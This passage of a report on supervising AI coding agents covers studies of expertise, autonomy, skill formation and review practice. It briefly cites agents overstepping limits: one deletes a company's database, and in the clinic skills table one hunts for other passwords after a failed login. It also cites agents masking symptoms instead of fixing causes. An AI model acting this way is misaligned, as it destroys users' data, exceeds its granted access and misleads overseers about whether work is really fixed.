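Suppose three people at the clinic each ask an agent to build the late-cancellation fee. A developer who has programmed for 20 years but never used an agent would probably ask how the database stores prices. A receptionist who has never programmed but applies the cancellation policy every day would notice that an invoice for 40 pence looks wrong. A graduate in a first job who has used agents since university might be quickest to see that the agent is repeating itself without making progress.

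Studies often use "experience" to cover years of programming, knowledge of the problem and practice with the tool, but these affect supervision differently. A developer can be experienced in one of these ways and a beginner in the others.

### Knowledge of the problem

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Claude based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who tended to correct whom.

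The rating reflects a person's expertise in the task at hand, not their overall experience, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust language counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert by telling the agent exactly which rules a script must enforce and catching the case it gets wrong.

A model also judged from the transcript whether the user had achieved their goal. Anthropic counted a success as verified only if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work or the user's explicit confirmation.

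| Outcome | Novices | Users with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success in sessions that ran into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Troubled sessions that failed with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

For these figures, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, so the gap isn't simply due to experts choosing different tasks. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, which suggests that a working knowledge of the problem brings most of the benefit.

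One reason may be that agents leave people more of the decisions about what to do than about how to do it. On average, users made about 70% of the first kind and 20% of the second. A receptionist, for example, can say when a fee applies without knowing how to write the code that charges it.

Experts also got more work from each prompt. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice prompt. Much of this gap seems to come from differences in the work and the users. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% before the adjustment.

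### What a successful transcript leaves out

The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript, so they may influence each other. If an agent makes a mess and the user can only reply "still broken", the user looks like a novice partly because the session went badly. Success is also easier to verify when people run tests and commit their work. A beginner who copies a working script and closes the window may leave no hard evidence of success, so the 15% for novices probably understates how often they got what they wanted.

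A session can count as a verified success even if its code is bad. The agent's cancellation fee charged patients 40 pence, and the clinic's appointments page let Ben read about Anna's visit. Both changes passed their tests, so either session could have counted as a verified success if the developer had committed the code. Anthropic couldn't see whether people used the code afterwards, let alone whether it was secure or easy to maintain a year later.

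### People who don't write software for a living

Anthropic inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as the files they worked with and the vocabulary they used. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The two groups reached at least partial success at almost the same rate (89% and 88%).

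Managers did slightly better than software workers on verified success. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, but also that they may be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success.

This doesn't show that a lawyer could take over a software engineer's work, because the two may be asking for different kinds of programs. In one of Anthropic's examples, a lawyer builds a script to find missing clauses in a folder of contracts, and can check the results by reading a few of the contracts. A website that stores patients' records is harder to check, because it can appear to work perfectly while exposing the records.

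People can also understand the problem without knowing which technical questions to ask. The receptionist knows that only doctors may read medical notes, which is the rule the agent lacks. But someone who has never built a website may not realise that the software needs code to enforce that rule, and so may never mention it to the agent. Many of the people whose Lovable apps exposed users' data were probably in this position.

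### Practice with the tool

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.

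Experienced users trust the agent more than newcomers do, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers check actions one by one, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. A user who sees a permission prompt before each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, whereas a user with auto-approve on has to interrupt the agent. In the August–September 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

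Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may simply not have changed the setting.

The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. They may have already preferred auto-approve in their first week, in which case practice didn't change them much.

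More interruptions don't necessarily mean that people catch more mistakes. In Claude's analysis of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to give the agent missing technical context or correct it, 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Interrupting works best when an agent is gradually heading in the wrong direction, but offers little protection against a single harmful command. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database with one request, so someone watching would have had almost no time to react.

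The figures for beginners are probably out of date, because many have started in auto mode since August 2026 instead of approving each action.

### Why developers give agents different amounts of freedom

Developers differ in many ways besides their practice with the tool. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, how much freedom an agent got depended far more on the developer than on the activity.

Developers gave agents the most freedom in testing, though 12% still supervised closely, and the least in planning, though 13% let the agent work independently.

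Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not make up for it with other checks. In 48 of 77 combinations of activity and action type, they also more often approved actions without looking at them closely. Autonomy was not significantly linked to the use of any safeguard, such as restricting what the agent can access.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, looked for reasons behind such differences among 448 developers at Microsoft. They asked the developers to write about where they did and didn't want AI involved in their work. Three language models then sorted 1,535 answers by the most independence the developer would allow AI on a task. Two researchers checked a sample and agreed closely with the models' sorting.

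In 74% of the answers, developers wanted to approve AI's work before it took effect, limit AI to suggestions or keep it out altogether. In 10%, they would let AI go ahead unless they stopped it, and in the remaining 16%, they would let it work almost entirely alone.

These answers almost certainly date from July 2025. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), by four of the same researchers, describes a survey from that month with the same questions, sent to the same number of Microsoft developers. That survey had 860 usable responses, the same number Choudhuri and colleagues had before they removed people whose written answers had too little detail to classify.

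Developers accepted more autonomy from AI if they had more experience with it or were more comfortable with risk. Years of building software made no significant difference. Developers accepted less autonomy for design and planning than for coding, and less still for work such as mentoring and communication. They accepted more for testing, code review and security.

Developers who felt more accountable for the result were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. One said that approving a change "puts my name on it". Those who saw a task as part of their professional identity were less willing to give up the final decision. Developers were more willing to let AI decide when the work was demanding, which is a concern if the hardest tasks are also the ones that most need checking.

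The factors the researchers measured, including the type of work, together explained only 7% of the variation. Other lasting differences between individuals explained a further 42%. This fits Wu and colleagues' result, although they asked about the autonomy people already gave their agents, while Microsoft's developers described what they would accept over the next one to three years.

### Juniors and an unfamiliar program

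Few researchers have watched beginners supervise an agent. Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, gave ten engineers with at most a year of full-time experience 30 minutes to debug a web application they had never seen. They could use Cursor either to answer questions about the code or to change it. The application had three bugs, and the researchers had turned off its error messages, so the juniors had to work from what they saw on the screen. Five senior engineers had helped choose the task, and five others later reviewed the juniors' code and prompts.

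Five juniors fixed all three bugs, taking between 13 and 26 minutes. Three fixed two, one fixed one, and one fixed none.

The two who fixed the fewest made opposite mistakes. One relied heavily on the agent and kept prompting without reading the results, which a senior reviewer called a "prompting spiral". The other didn't know the programming language well and mostly asked the agent about concepts instead of letting it try a fix. This junior later thought relying on the agent more would have been better.

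One of the juniors who succeeded began by asking questions to understand the problem. When the agent proposed deleting a lot of code to fix a narrow bug, this junior refused, and still finished in 14 minutes. Another junior fixed all three bugs, then asked how the fixes worked and took notes. The quickest junior stopped after seven minutes with one bug unfixed.

Juniors and seniors both said that in code they knew well, they gave the agent small tasks and wanted changes short enough to read. They differed more in unfamiliar code, where juniors tended either to trust the agent too much or to avoid it. Seniors used it to find their way around while making the design decisions themselves. One senior preferred requests that left little room for a misleading answer, such as "can you show me the code path".

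The seniors didn't do the debugging task, so the study can't show that they would have done better. Huang and colleagues found that professionals kept close control of their agents, but they didn't observe any beginners for comparison. Studies of students don't provide that comparison either, because the students in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* received feedback alongside the planted bugs. Feng and colleagues studied only ten juniors, so their results are better evidence of the mistakes beginners can make than of how often they make them.

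The study also shows that supervision depends partly on the employer. Of the 20 engineers, 16 said their companies encouraged them to use AI. Some employers required particular tools, while others banned agents or allowed only approved models. A junior engineer whose company demands daily use of an agent may look more trusting than one whose company forbids agents, even if both have the same opinion of the code agents write.

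Feng and colleagues suggest that juniors submit their most important prompts with their code and explain those prompts. A senior could then see whether the junior had a theory about the bug or had just kept asking the agent to try again. This would add to the reviewers' work, and one senior already warned that AI can produce more code than reviewers have the energy to understand.

### Experienced developers can misjudge the time saved

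Even experienced developers can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

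Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

These developers knew their projects and had typically programmed for over a decade, but only 44% had previously used Cursor, the trial's main AI tool. The researchers gave them basic training. Lack of practice may have contributed to the slowdown, though the trial didn't compare trained and untrained developers. The models were also much weaker than today's, so the 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest.

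METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February 2026.

| Data from | Developers | Task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 experienced maintainers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
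| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer results are compatible with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks AI would have helped with most. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

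METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but its other estimates vary widely. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026, how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 times to 13 times, and METR treats these estimates as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

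In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had made their work 2 times as valuable in March 2026 and 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At the earlier date, developers in METR's first trial were taking longer with AI while believing they were faster. The survey estimates were of value rather than time, so the two results don't contradict each other, but METR itself doubts the size of the estimates. Its staff gave the lowest estimates of any group it examined, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

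This matters because developers often decide whether to use an agent by guessing which way will be quicker. A team can test its guesses with a small version of METR's first trial. It could list similar tasks in advance, toss a coin for each to decide whether to use the agent, and record how long each change takes to pass review. Even with 246 tasks, METR could only narrow its estimate of the slowdown to between 2% and 39%, so a few dozen tasks would reveal only a large difference.

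## Which skills supervision needs and how people acquire them

Supervising an agent takes several skills, and someone can be good at some but not others. The table lists eight, each with a failure it helps to prevent.

| Skill | Failure it helps to prevent | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Stating requirements | The agent fills a gap with a wrong guess | Nobody tells the agent who may see an appointment |
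| Dividing work | A change is too large to check | One request covers reminders, fees and deposits |
| Reading unfamiliar code | Someone accepts code that only looks right | The fee code compares pence with pounds |
| Debugging | The agent hides a symptom and leaves the cause | Patients get two reminders, so the agent deletes one of each pair |
| Designing tests | The tests share the code's mistake | Every fee test uses prices in pounds |
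| Judging architecture | Working code becomes hard to change | The project gains a second price-lookup function |
| Recognising security risks | Strangers can reach private data | Ben reads about Anna's visit |
| Knowing when to stop an agent | The agent wastes hours or does damage | After a failed login, the agent starts looking for other passwords |

Stating requirements takes little programming knowledge, but finding the cause of a bug or judging a design is much harder for someone who has never written software.

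### Mistakes that surface at different times

*The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), an article on software author Martin Fowler's website, describes how a developer with over 20 years' experience corrected agents in early 2025. The developer almost always used them to change existing software. The article sorts the agents' mistakes by how far the harm would have spread.

The least harmful mistakes only delay the next commit, because the code visibly doesn't work. In one case, a build failed, and the agent blamed the processor settings and changed them. The developer recognised from earlier projects that the real cause was a folder of libraries built for a different type of processor.

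Others cause trouble for colleagues during the team's current iteration, a short planned period of work. When a build ran out of memory, an agent raised the memory limit without asking why the build needed so much. A colleague might later have had to investigate the same problem without knowing what the agent had changed. In another case, an agent tried to convert every part of an interface to a new technology at once. Converting one part and connecting it to the rest of the system would have shown much sooner whether the plan worked.

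The longest-lasting mistakes make the code harder to maintain. Agents rebuilt a component that already existed, wrote tests that repeated other tests, and added features nobody needed yet. The developer's experience mattered most with these mistakes, because the code works at first and the problems may not appear for months.

Agents have improved greatly since then, but this last kind of mistake is still common. In the August–September 2026 survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often over-engineered solutions, and 65% had noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

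The article also advises developers to stop a session when they feel overwhelmed, then start again with a better prompt or write the code themselves. In the 2026 survey, 37% of respondents often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused. Setting a limit in advance, such as three failed attempts at the same bug, makes it easier to stop in time.

### A trial of learning with and without AI

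Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether developers learn less when AI helps them. The 52 participants knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that keeps counting while other functions run.

The researchers randomly gave half of the participants an AI chat assistant that could see their code and write complete, correct answers. Everyone could search the web. All participants then took a 14-question quiz on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio, without AI.

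According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging questions. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical participant with AI ran into one. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learned how Trio works by resolving those errors themselves.

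Screen recordings revealed six ways of using the assistant:

| Way of using AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
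| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find or fix faults | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The people in the first and fourth rows all had AI write their code, but those in the first row then asked questions about it. Retyping the AI's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores, so the extra thinking may matter more than the extra time.

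These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant. More curious or able participants may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence that access to AI lowered scores than that better habits would raise them. It also covered only one library, and participants took the quiz straight afterwards. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning even more than a chat assistant does, because agents leave people less to do.

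### Later trials

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

Agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features without the agent. Agent users did only slightly better at this, although they started with more complete code. After the researchers adjusted for that advantage, agent users did worse.

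Careful review seemed to help. The seven students who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through automatically. But the careful group also knew more about web programming beforehand, and they still scored below the chatbot users' average. The six who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, no better than those who pasted in the task description. This doesn't fit the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's trial, though both comparisons involve too few people to be conclusive.

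The loss can last beyond the session. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 students three short C programming tasks, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the code (89% against 69%) but lower on questions about it, both immediately (41% against 53%) and two days later (39% against 52%). Some questions were about details of the solutions, which people remember better if they worked them out themselves, so the result shows weaker memory of the work but not necessarily weaker programming skill.

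AI doesn't always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

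These trials lasted days at most. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI, and instead measured likely signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs improved slightly less. A difference of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with a rating gain about 6% smaller than average.

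Yao found no significant link among users who had qualified for major contests that ban AI. These users may have used AI to help them practise rather than to solve the problems for them, although strong programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt without AI.

### Learning to review code without writing it

Reviewing an agent's code takes skills that developers used to gain by writing code, and agents now do much of the writing. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers reported that they broke problems into parts and used a debugger less often when they worked with AI, so they get less practice in two of the eight skills. Bainbridge raised the same problem about later generations of plant operators.

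People can also lose skills they already have. Yao cites a study of doctors who began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% before they began using it to 22.4% afterward. The programming trials tested how people learn something new, so they can't show whether experienced developers lose skills in the same way.

Juniors may not get the practice at all. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea in March 2026. They concluded that seniors working with AI now do the small bug fixes and routine coding that companies used to give to juniors. The interviews explain how juniors could lose this practice but can't show how common the loss is, because Yu and Moon recruited through their own contacts and none of the eight younger people had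 started work in the industry.

### Whether knowledge of the problem is enough

One argument is that future supervisors won't need much coding experience, because knowing the problem matters more. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions supports this. Success rose with the user's knowledge of the task, and people who worked outside software did nearly as well as software professionals.

Programming knowledge seems to help even people who never look at the code. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 students build small web applications by describing them to an AI. Students who scored higher on a computer science test tended to do better (a correlation of 0.39), as did those who scored higher on a writing test (0.29). The link with computer science remained after the researchers adjusted for general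 reasoning ability. The researchers didn't measure knowledge of a particular field, so the study can't show whether such knowledge matters more.

Balepur and colleagues found that coding background made little difference to how well agent users completed the first task but strongly predicted how well they understood the result. A team that judges only the finished website could wrongly conclude that coding knowledge no longer matters.

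An experiment could test the two views. People with and without coding experience would supervise an agent building the clinic's software, and half of each group would have worked at a clinic. The researchers would plant some faults that are visible in use, such as a 40-pence invoice, and others that are not, such as the missing access check. Six months later, each person would supervise a change to the same software.

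If knowledge of the problem matters more than knowledge of programming, clinic staff who can't program should catch at least as many serious faults as programmers who have never worked at a clinic. If the staff catch the invoice fault but miss the access-check fault, the clinic needs both kinds of knowledge. The existing evidence suggests that both are needed, because Anthropic's study didn't measure security or maintainability. A longer study would also have to compare reviewers who learned to program mostly through agents with those who learned by writing code.

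### How developers keep up their skills

In Wu and colleagues' study, 51% of respondents sometimes work without an agent for understanding or practice, and one Reddit user in Park and colleagues' data periodically rewrote risky code by hand. Neither study measured whether this preserves skill. It makes sense to practise debugging, because it had the widest gap in Shen and Tamkin's trial and developers need it when an agent gets stuck.

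In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 others build an application. Developers understood code better if they had written it or it followed their team's shared conventions, but seniority made no clear difference. In the survey, 93% said AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. Those who read code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs, though they may also differ in other ways.

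A team can therefore make code easier to understand by agreeing on how to write it. The article on Fowler's site also suggests programming in pairs and keeping a "go-wrong" log of problems that AI-written code causes, for the team to discuss every week. Beginners could learn from such a log without making every mistake themselves.

### Teaching people to supervise agents

Universities have begun to teach these skills. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that Boston University's curriculum covers how to check and maintain AI-generated code. The paper also recommends teaching test design, secure coding and recovery from failures. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) adds permission limits and rules for when to stop an agent. Both papers recommend teaching more than how to write better prompts.

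Giving students agents doesn't teach them to supervise. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto and Freitas (2026) studied a course in which 18 pairs of students built applications from written specifications. The specifications were supposed to keep students in control, but agents wrote 69% of them, sometimes from a prompt of only a few words. Most students couldn't explain the code to a colleague or change it without the agent. Pinto and Freitas recommend grading students on what they specify, review and can explain, instead of on the finished application.

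Yao describes a similar proposal from a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students could use AI freely on assignments if the course's main assessment banned it. They would then have a reason to learn from the AI's answers, because they would need the skill for the exam.

Other training focuses on the tasks that surround writing code. *AgentForge* (Fang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a practice system in which a beginner takes one of four jobs in a software repair (planning, writing, reviewing or testing) while AI agents do the other three. Participants said they understood software repair and working with agents better afterwards, but self-reports are weaker evidence than a test of their skills. Employers have begun to offer training too. The South African software company KRS finished its first "AI-first" graduate programme in 2026.

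### Entry-level jobs and what employers ask for

Beginners need a job to get much of this practice, and recent figures suggest that entry-level jobs have become harder to find. *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that advertised jobs for beginner software developers fell 27% in four years, while senior developers' pay jumped. *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reported in October that US software job listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among young developers had fallen 20%.

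Employers also ask for different skills. In a survey cited by Yu and Moon, South Korean software experts said employers now most want creative problem-solving, skill with AI and knowledge of the business area. Technical coding skills used to come first. *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026) reports that more graduates in the US are finding work at smaller companies that want help deciding what to do with AI.

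More encouragingly, a report by CodeYourFuture, a British charity that trains people for technology jobs, found that 48% of UK firms planned to expand their software workforce (The Global Recruiter's *Tech "Job-pocalypse" Exaggerated says CodeYourFuture* (2026)). However, the firms may not carry out these plans, and they could fill any new jobs with experienced people.

KRS's *AI could change how businesses recruit junior software developers* (2026) argues that companies are overlooking juniors who could benefit from AI. It cites three experiments with 4,867 developers, in which using AI increased the number of completed tasks by about 26%, and by more for less experienced developers. But those experiments tested code completion rather than agents, and finishing more tasks doesn't mean someone has learned to check the work.

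### How much of the hiring decline comes from AI

AI can't be the only cause. Yu and Moon point out that employment in AI-exposed entry-level jobs began to weaken in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and rising interest rates then made expansion more expensive. Hollingsworth and Forster put unemployment among recent US computer science and computer engineering graduates at about 7.1%, and attribute it partly to the huge number of students who enrolled during the coding boom.

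The best evidence that AI plays a part comes from comparing occupations. KRS cites August 2026 research from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on US workers aged 22 to 25. In occupations highly exposed to AI, their employment was 19% below the level that trends in less exposed occupations would predict. The comparison removes some of the effect of a general slowdown, which would affect both groups. It can't fully remove the effect of the pandemic hiring boom, which was especially strong in technology.

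The October figures also suggest more than an ordinary slump, because young developers did not benefit when job listings recovered. But companies may have preferred experienced developers whom other firms had laid off. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring, but these figures can't show by how much. A better test would compare companies that adopted agents at different times, as Chen and Stratton did for output, and check whether each hired fewer juniors afterwards.

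*Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that computer science enrolment at four-year US colleges fell 8.1% in the 2025–26 academic year, the steepest drop of any subject. Unemployment among computer science graduates could fall in a few years, even if companies offer no more junior jobs than they do now, because fewer graduates would be looking for work.

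## The dispute over names and over whether a person must read the code

Developers disagree about whether people will still have to read code, and the answer affects how much new developers should learn about reading it. The argument is hard to follow because developers use the same names for different ways of working. For example, one might use "vibe coding" to mean making a weekend game without anyone looking at the code, while another might use it to mean building a payment system and having two engineers review it.

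### Where the names came from

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, introduced the term "vibe coding" in a social media post in February 2025. He described accepting every edit without reading the diff, pasting in error messages without comment, and asking for random changes until a bug went away. He recommended this only for "throwaway weekend projects". A year later, he called the post a "throwaway tweet", as quoted in TeamDay's *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*.

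People soon used "vibe coding" to mean any programming with AI. Willison objected in March in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025), and defined vibe coding as building software with a language model "without reviewing the code it writes". By this definition, someone who reviews the code, tests it and can explain it is doing ordinary software development. Willison also didn't want the name to become an insult, because vibe coding lets people with no training automate their own tedious tasks. By May, Willison was calling the narrow definition "a hill I am willing to die on", as Reece (2025) records.

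Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who used to work at Google Brain, disliked the name for a different reason. He told a conference in May 2025 that it misled people into thinking engineers just "go with the vibes", when a day of coding with AI left him "frankly exhausted" (Slashdot's *Andrew Ng Says Vibe Coding is a Bad Name*). He did not object to the practice, and later told another audience not to code by hand (ITPro's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng thinks everyone should learn programming*).

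These objections had little effect on how people used the term. A 2025 book called *Vibe Coding* includes the step "Review with Care" in a diagram (IT Revolution's *Vibe Coding Audio Supplement* (2025)), although Willison's definition rules out such review. In November 2025, Collins Dictionary made "vibe coding" its word of the year. The definition in The Jordan Times' *'Vibe coding' named word of the year by Collins dictionary* covers any use of AI to turn ordinary language into code, whether or not anyone reads the code.

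Professionals who did read the code therefore wanted a separate name for their work. Willison (2025), in *Vibe engineering*, proposed that name in October for experienced engineers who work faster with AI and stay accountable for the result, but it didn't catch on. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Engineering*, imagines a chief technology officer worrying on hearing that someone is "vibe engineering" the payment system.

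Osmani preferred "agentic engineering", which Karpathy had put forward that week, in February 2026. In the IBM article *What is agentic engineering?*, Gutowska (2026) credits Karpathy with coining the term. Karpathy himself wrote more modestly that many people had tried to find a better name and that this one was a "current favourite" (*From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*).

| Term | What it was meant to exclude | Does someone read the code? | Does someone answer for it? |
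|---|---|---|---|
| Vibe coding (Karpathy, February 2025; Willison, March 2025) | Software whose code someone has reviewed | No | Karpathy doesn't say; Willison recommends it only where little can go wrong |
| Vibe coding (Collins, November 2025) | Writing the code yourself | Not specified | Not specified |
| Vibe engineering (Willison, October 2025) | Building software with no attention to how the code works | Yes, as part of a culture of code review | Yes |
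| Agentic engineering (Karpathy, February 2026) | Vibe coding | Someone oversees the agents, but not necessarily by reading | Not specified |
| Agentic engineering (Osmani, February 2026) | Work without a plan, review or tests | Yes, every diff | Yes |

*We should go from AI assisted coding to Vibe Engineering* suggests asking whether the model or the person owns the design. By that test, the professionals Huang and colleagues observed in 2025 were engineering, because they kept control of the design even when they didn't read all the code.

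The terms "vibe coding" and "agentic engineering" worked best when the people who read the code also took responsibility for it. By May 2026 that was no longer true of Willison, who admits in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026) to no longer reviewing every line that agents write, even for software other people rely on. Willison still takes responsibility for that software, so the practice isn't vibe coding in Karpathy's sense, but it doesn't meet Osmani's description of agentic engineering either. Readers can't use these terms to decide whether the practice is acceptable.

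### Read every change

Armin Ronacher, one of the engineers behind the coding agent Pi, argues in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that people must take responsibility if machines can't be accountable, and that they need to understand what they are responsible for. He concludes that agents should not produce more than people can understand, and that a project should slow incoming changes when they arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. The Pi project automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. OpenClaw, an AI agent project that didn't restrict contributions in this way, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026.

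Ronacher doesn't say that someone must read every line, but the argument implies that people should rarely merge changes they haven't read. The argument also draws on Ronacher's own experience. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) quotes Ronacher on two months of heavy prompting that produced many tools Ronacher never used.

Osmani's rule in February was stricter: review an agent's code as thoroughly as a colleague's, and leave out any module you can't explain.

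One reply is that a team can read all of its code and still not know what it does. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, many participants missed a defect and were confident in their verdict.

The other reply is about time. In *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026), Avery Pennarun, the chief executive of the networking company Tailscale, gives a rule of thumb that each layer of review makes work take ten times longer. A simple bug fix takes 30 minutes to write and five hours to get through a colleague's review. If a team of architects has to approve a design first, it takes about a week. Almost all the extra time is waiting. An agent that writes the fix in three minutes instead of 30 cuts the total, with review, from 330 minutes to 303, or by 8%. Pennarun admits that the factor of ten has no theory behind it, and some teams review much faster, but the saving would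 still be small wherever waiting takes up most of the time.

### Read according to risk

By June 2026, Osmani had moved towards the view that how closely a person reads code should depend on its risk. A person working alone on a program with no users doesn't need review to spread knowledge through a team. Osmani thinks much advice about review goes wrong because people working alone get it from people on teams, and vice versa.

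Willison compares agents to another team in a large company. If that team supplies a service for resizing images, other teams read the instructions, try it on some images, and read its code only if something goes wrong. Willison has begun to treat agents the same way for routine work, such as code that runs a database query and returns the results.

Willison also points out that Claude Code, unlike the other team, has no reputation to protect, which weakens the comparison. There is also a risk of what safety researchers call normalisation of deviance, in which people skip a check, nothing bad happens, and skipping it starts to seem safe. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one of every 200 routine changes. If a developer leaves 50 of them unread, there is a 78% chance that none contains a serious mistake, and the developer could then easily conclude that reviewing such changes is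 a waste of effort.

Code that is routine to write can still be risky. The clinic's appointments page closely resembled Willison's example, and it passed its tests even though it let Ben read about Anna's visit. Willison's trust may be justified for the code Willison writes, but a team should sort changes by both the data they involve and how hard they are to write.

Many reviewers may not know enough to do this sorting. In the LeadDev survey that Kerner reported in November 2026, only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the system's design and how far any damage could spread.

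### Rely on specifications and tests

The argument for reading little or none of the code is that review comes too late. Pennarun points out that a reviewer finds a mistake only after someone has made it, and the same mistake can come back next week. A reviewer's real job is therefore to make each comment unnecessary in future. For example, programmers used to argue in reviews about spaces and line breaks, until tools began formatting code automatically.

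The clinic's team could do this with the 40-pence fee by storing every amount as a "money" value that carries its unit. Code comparing pence with pounds then wouldn't run, so nobody would need to look for that error again.

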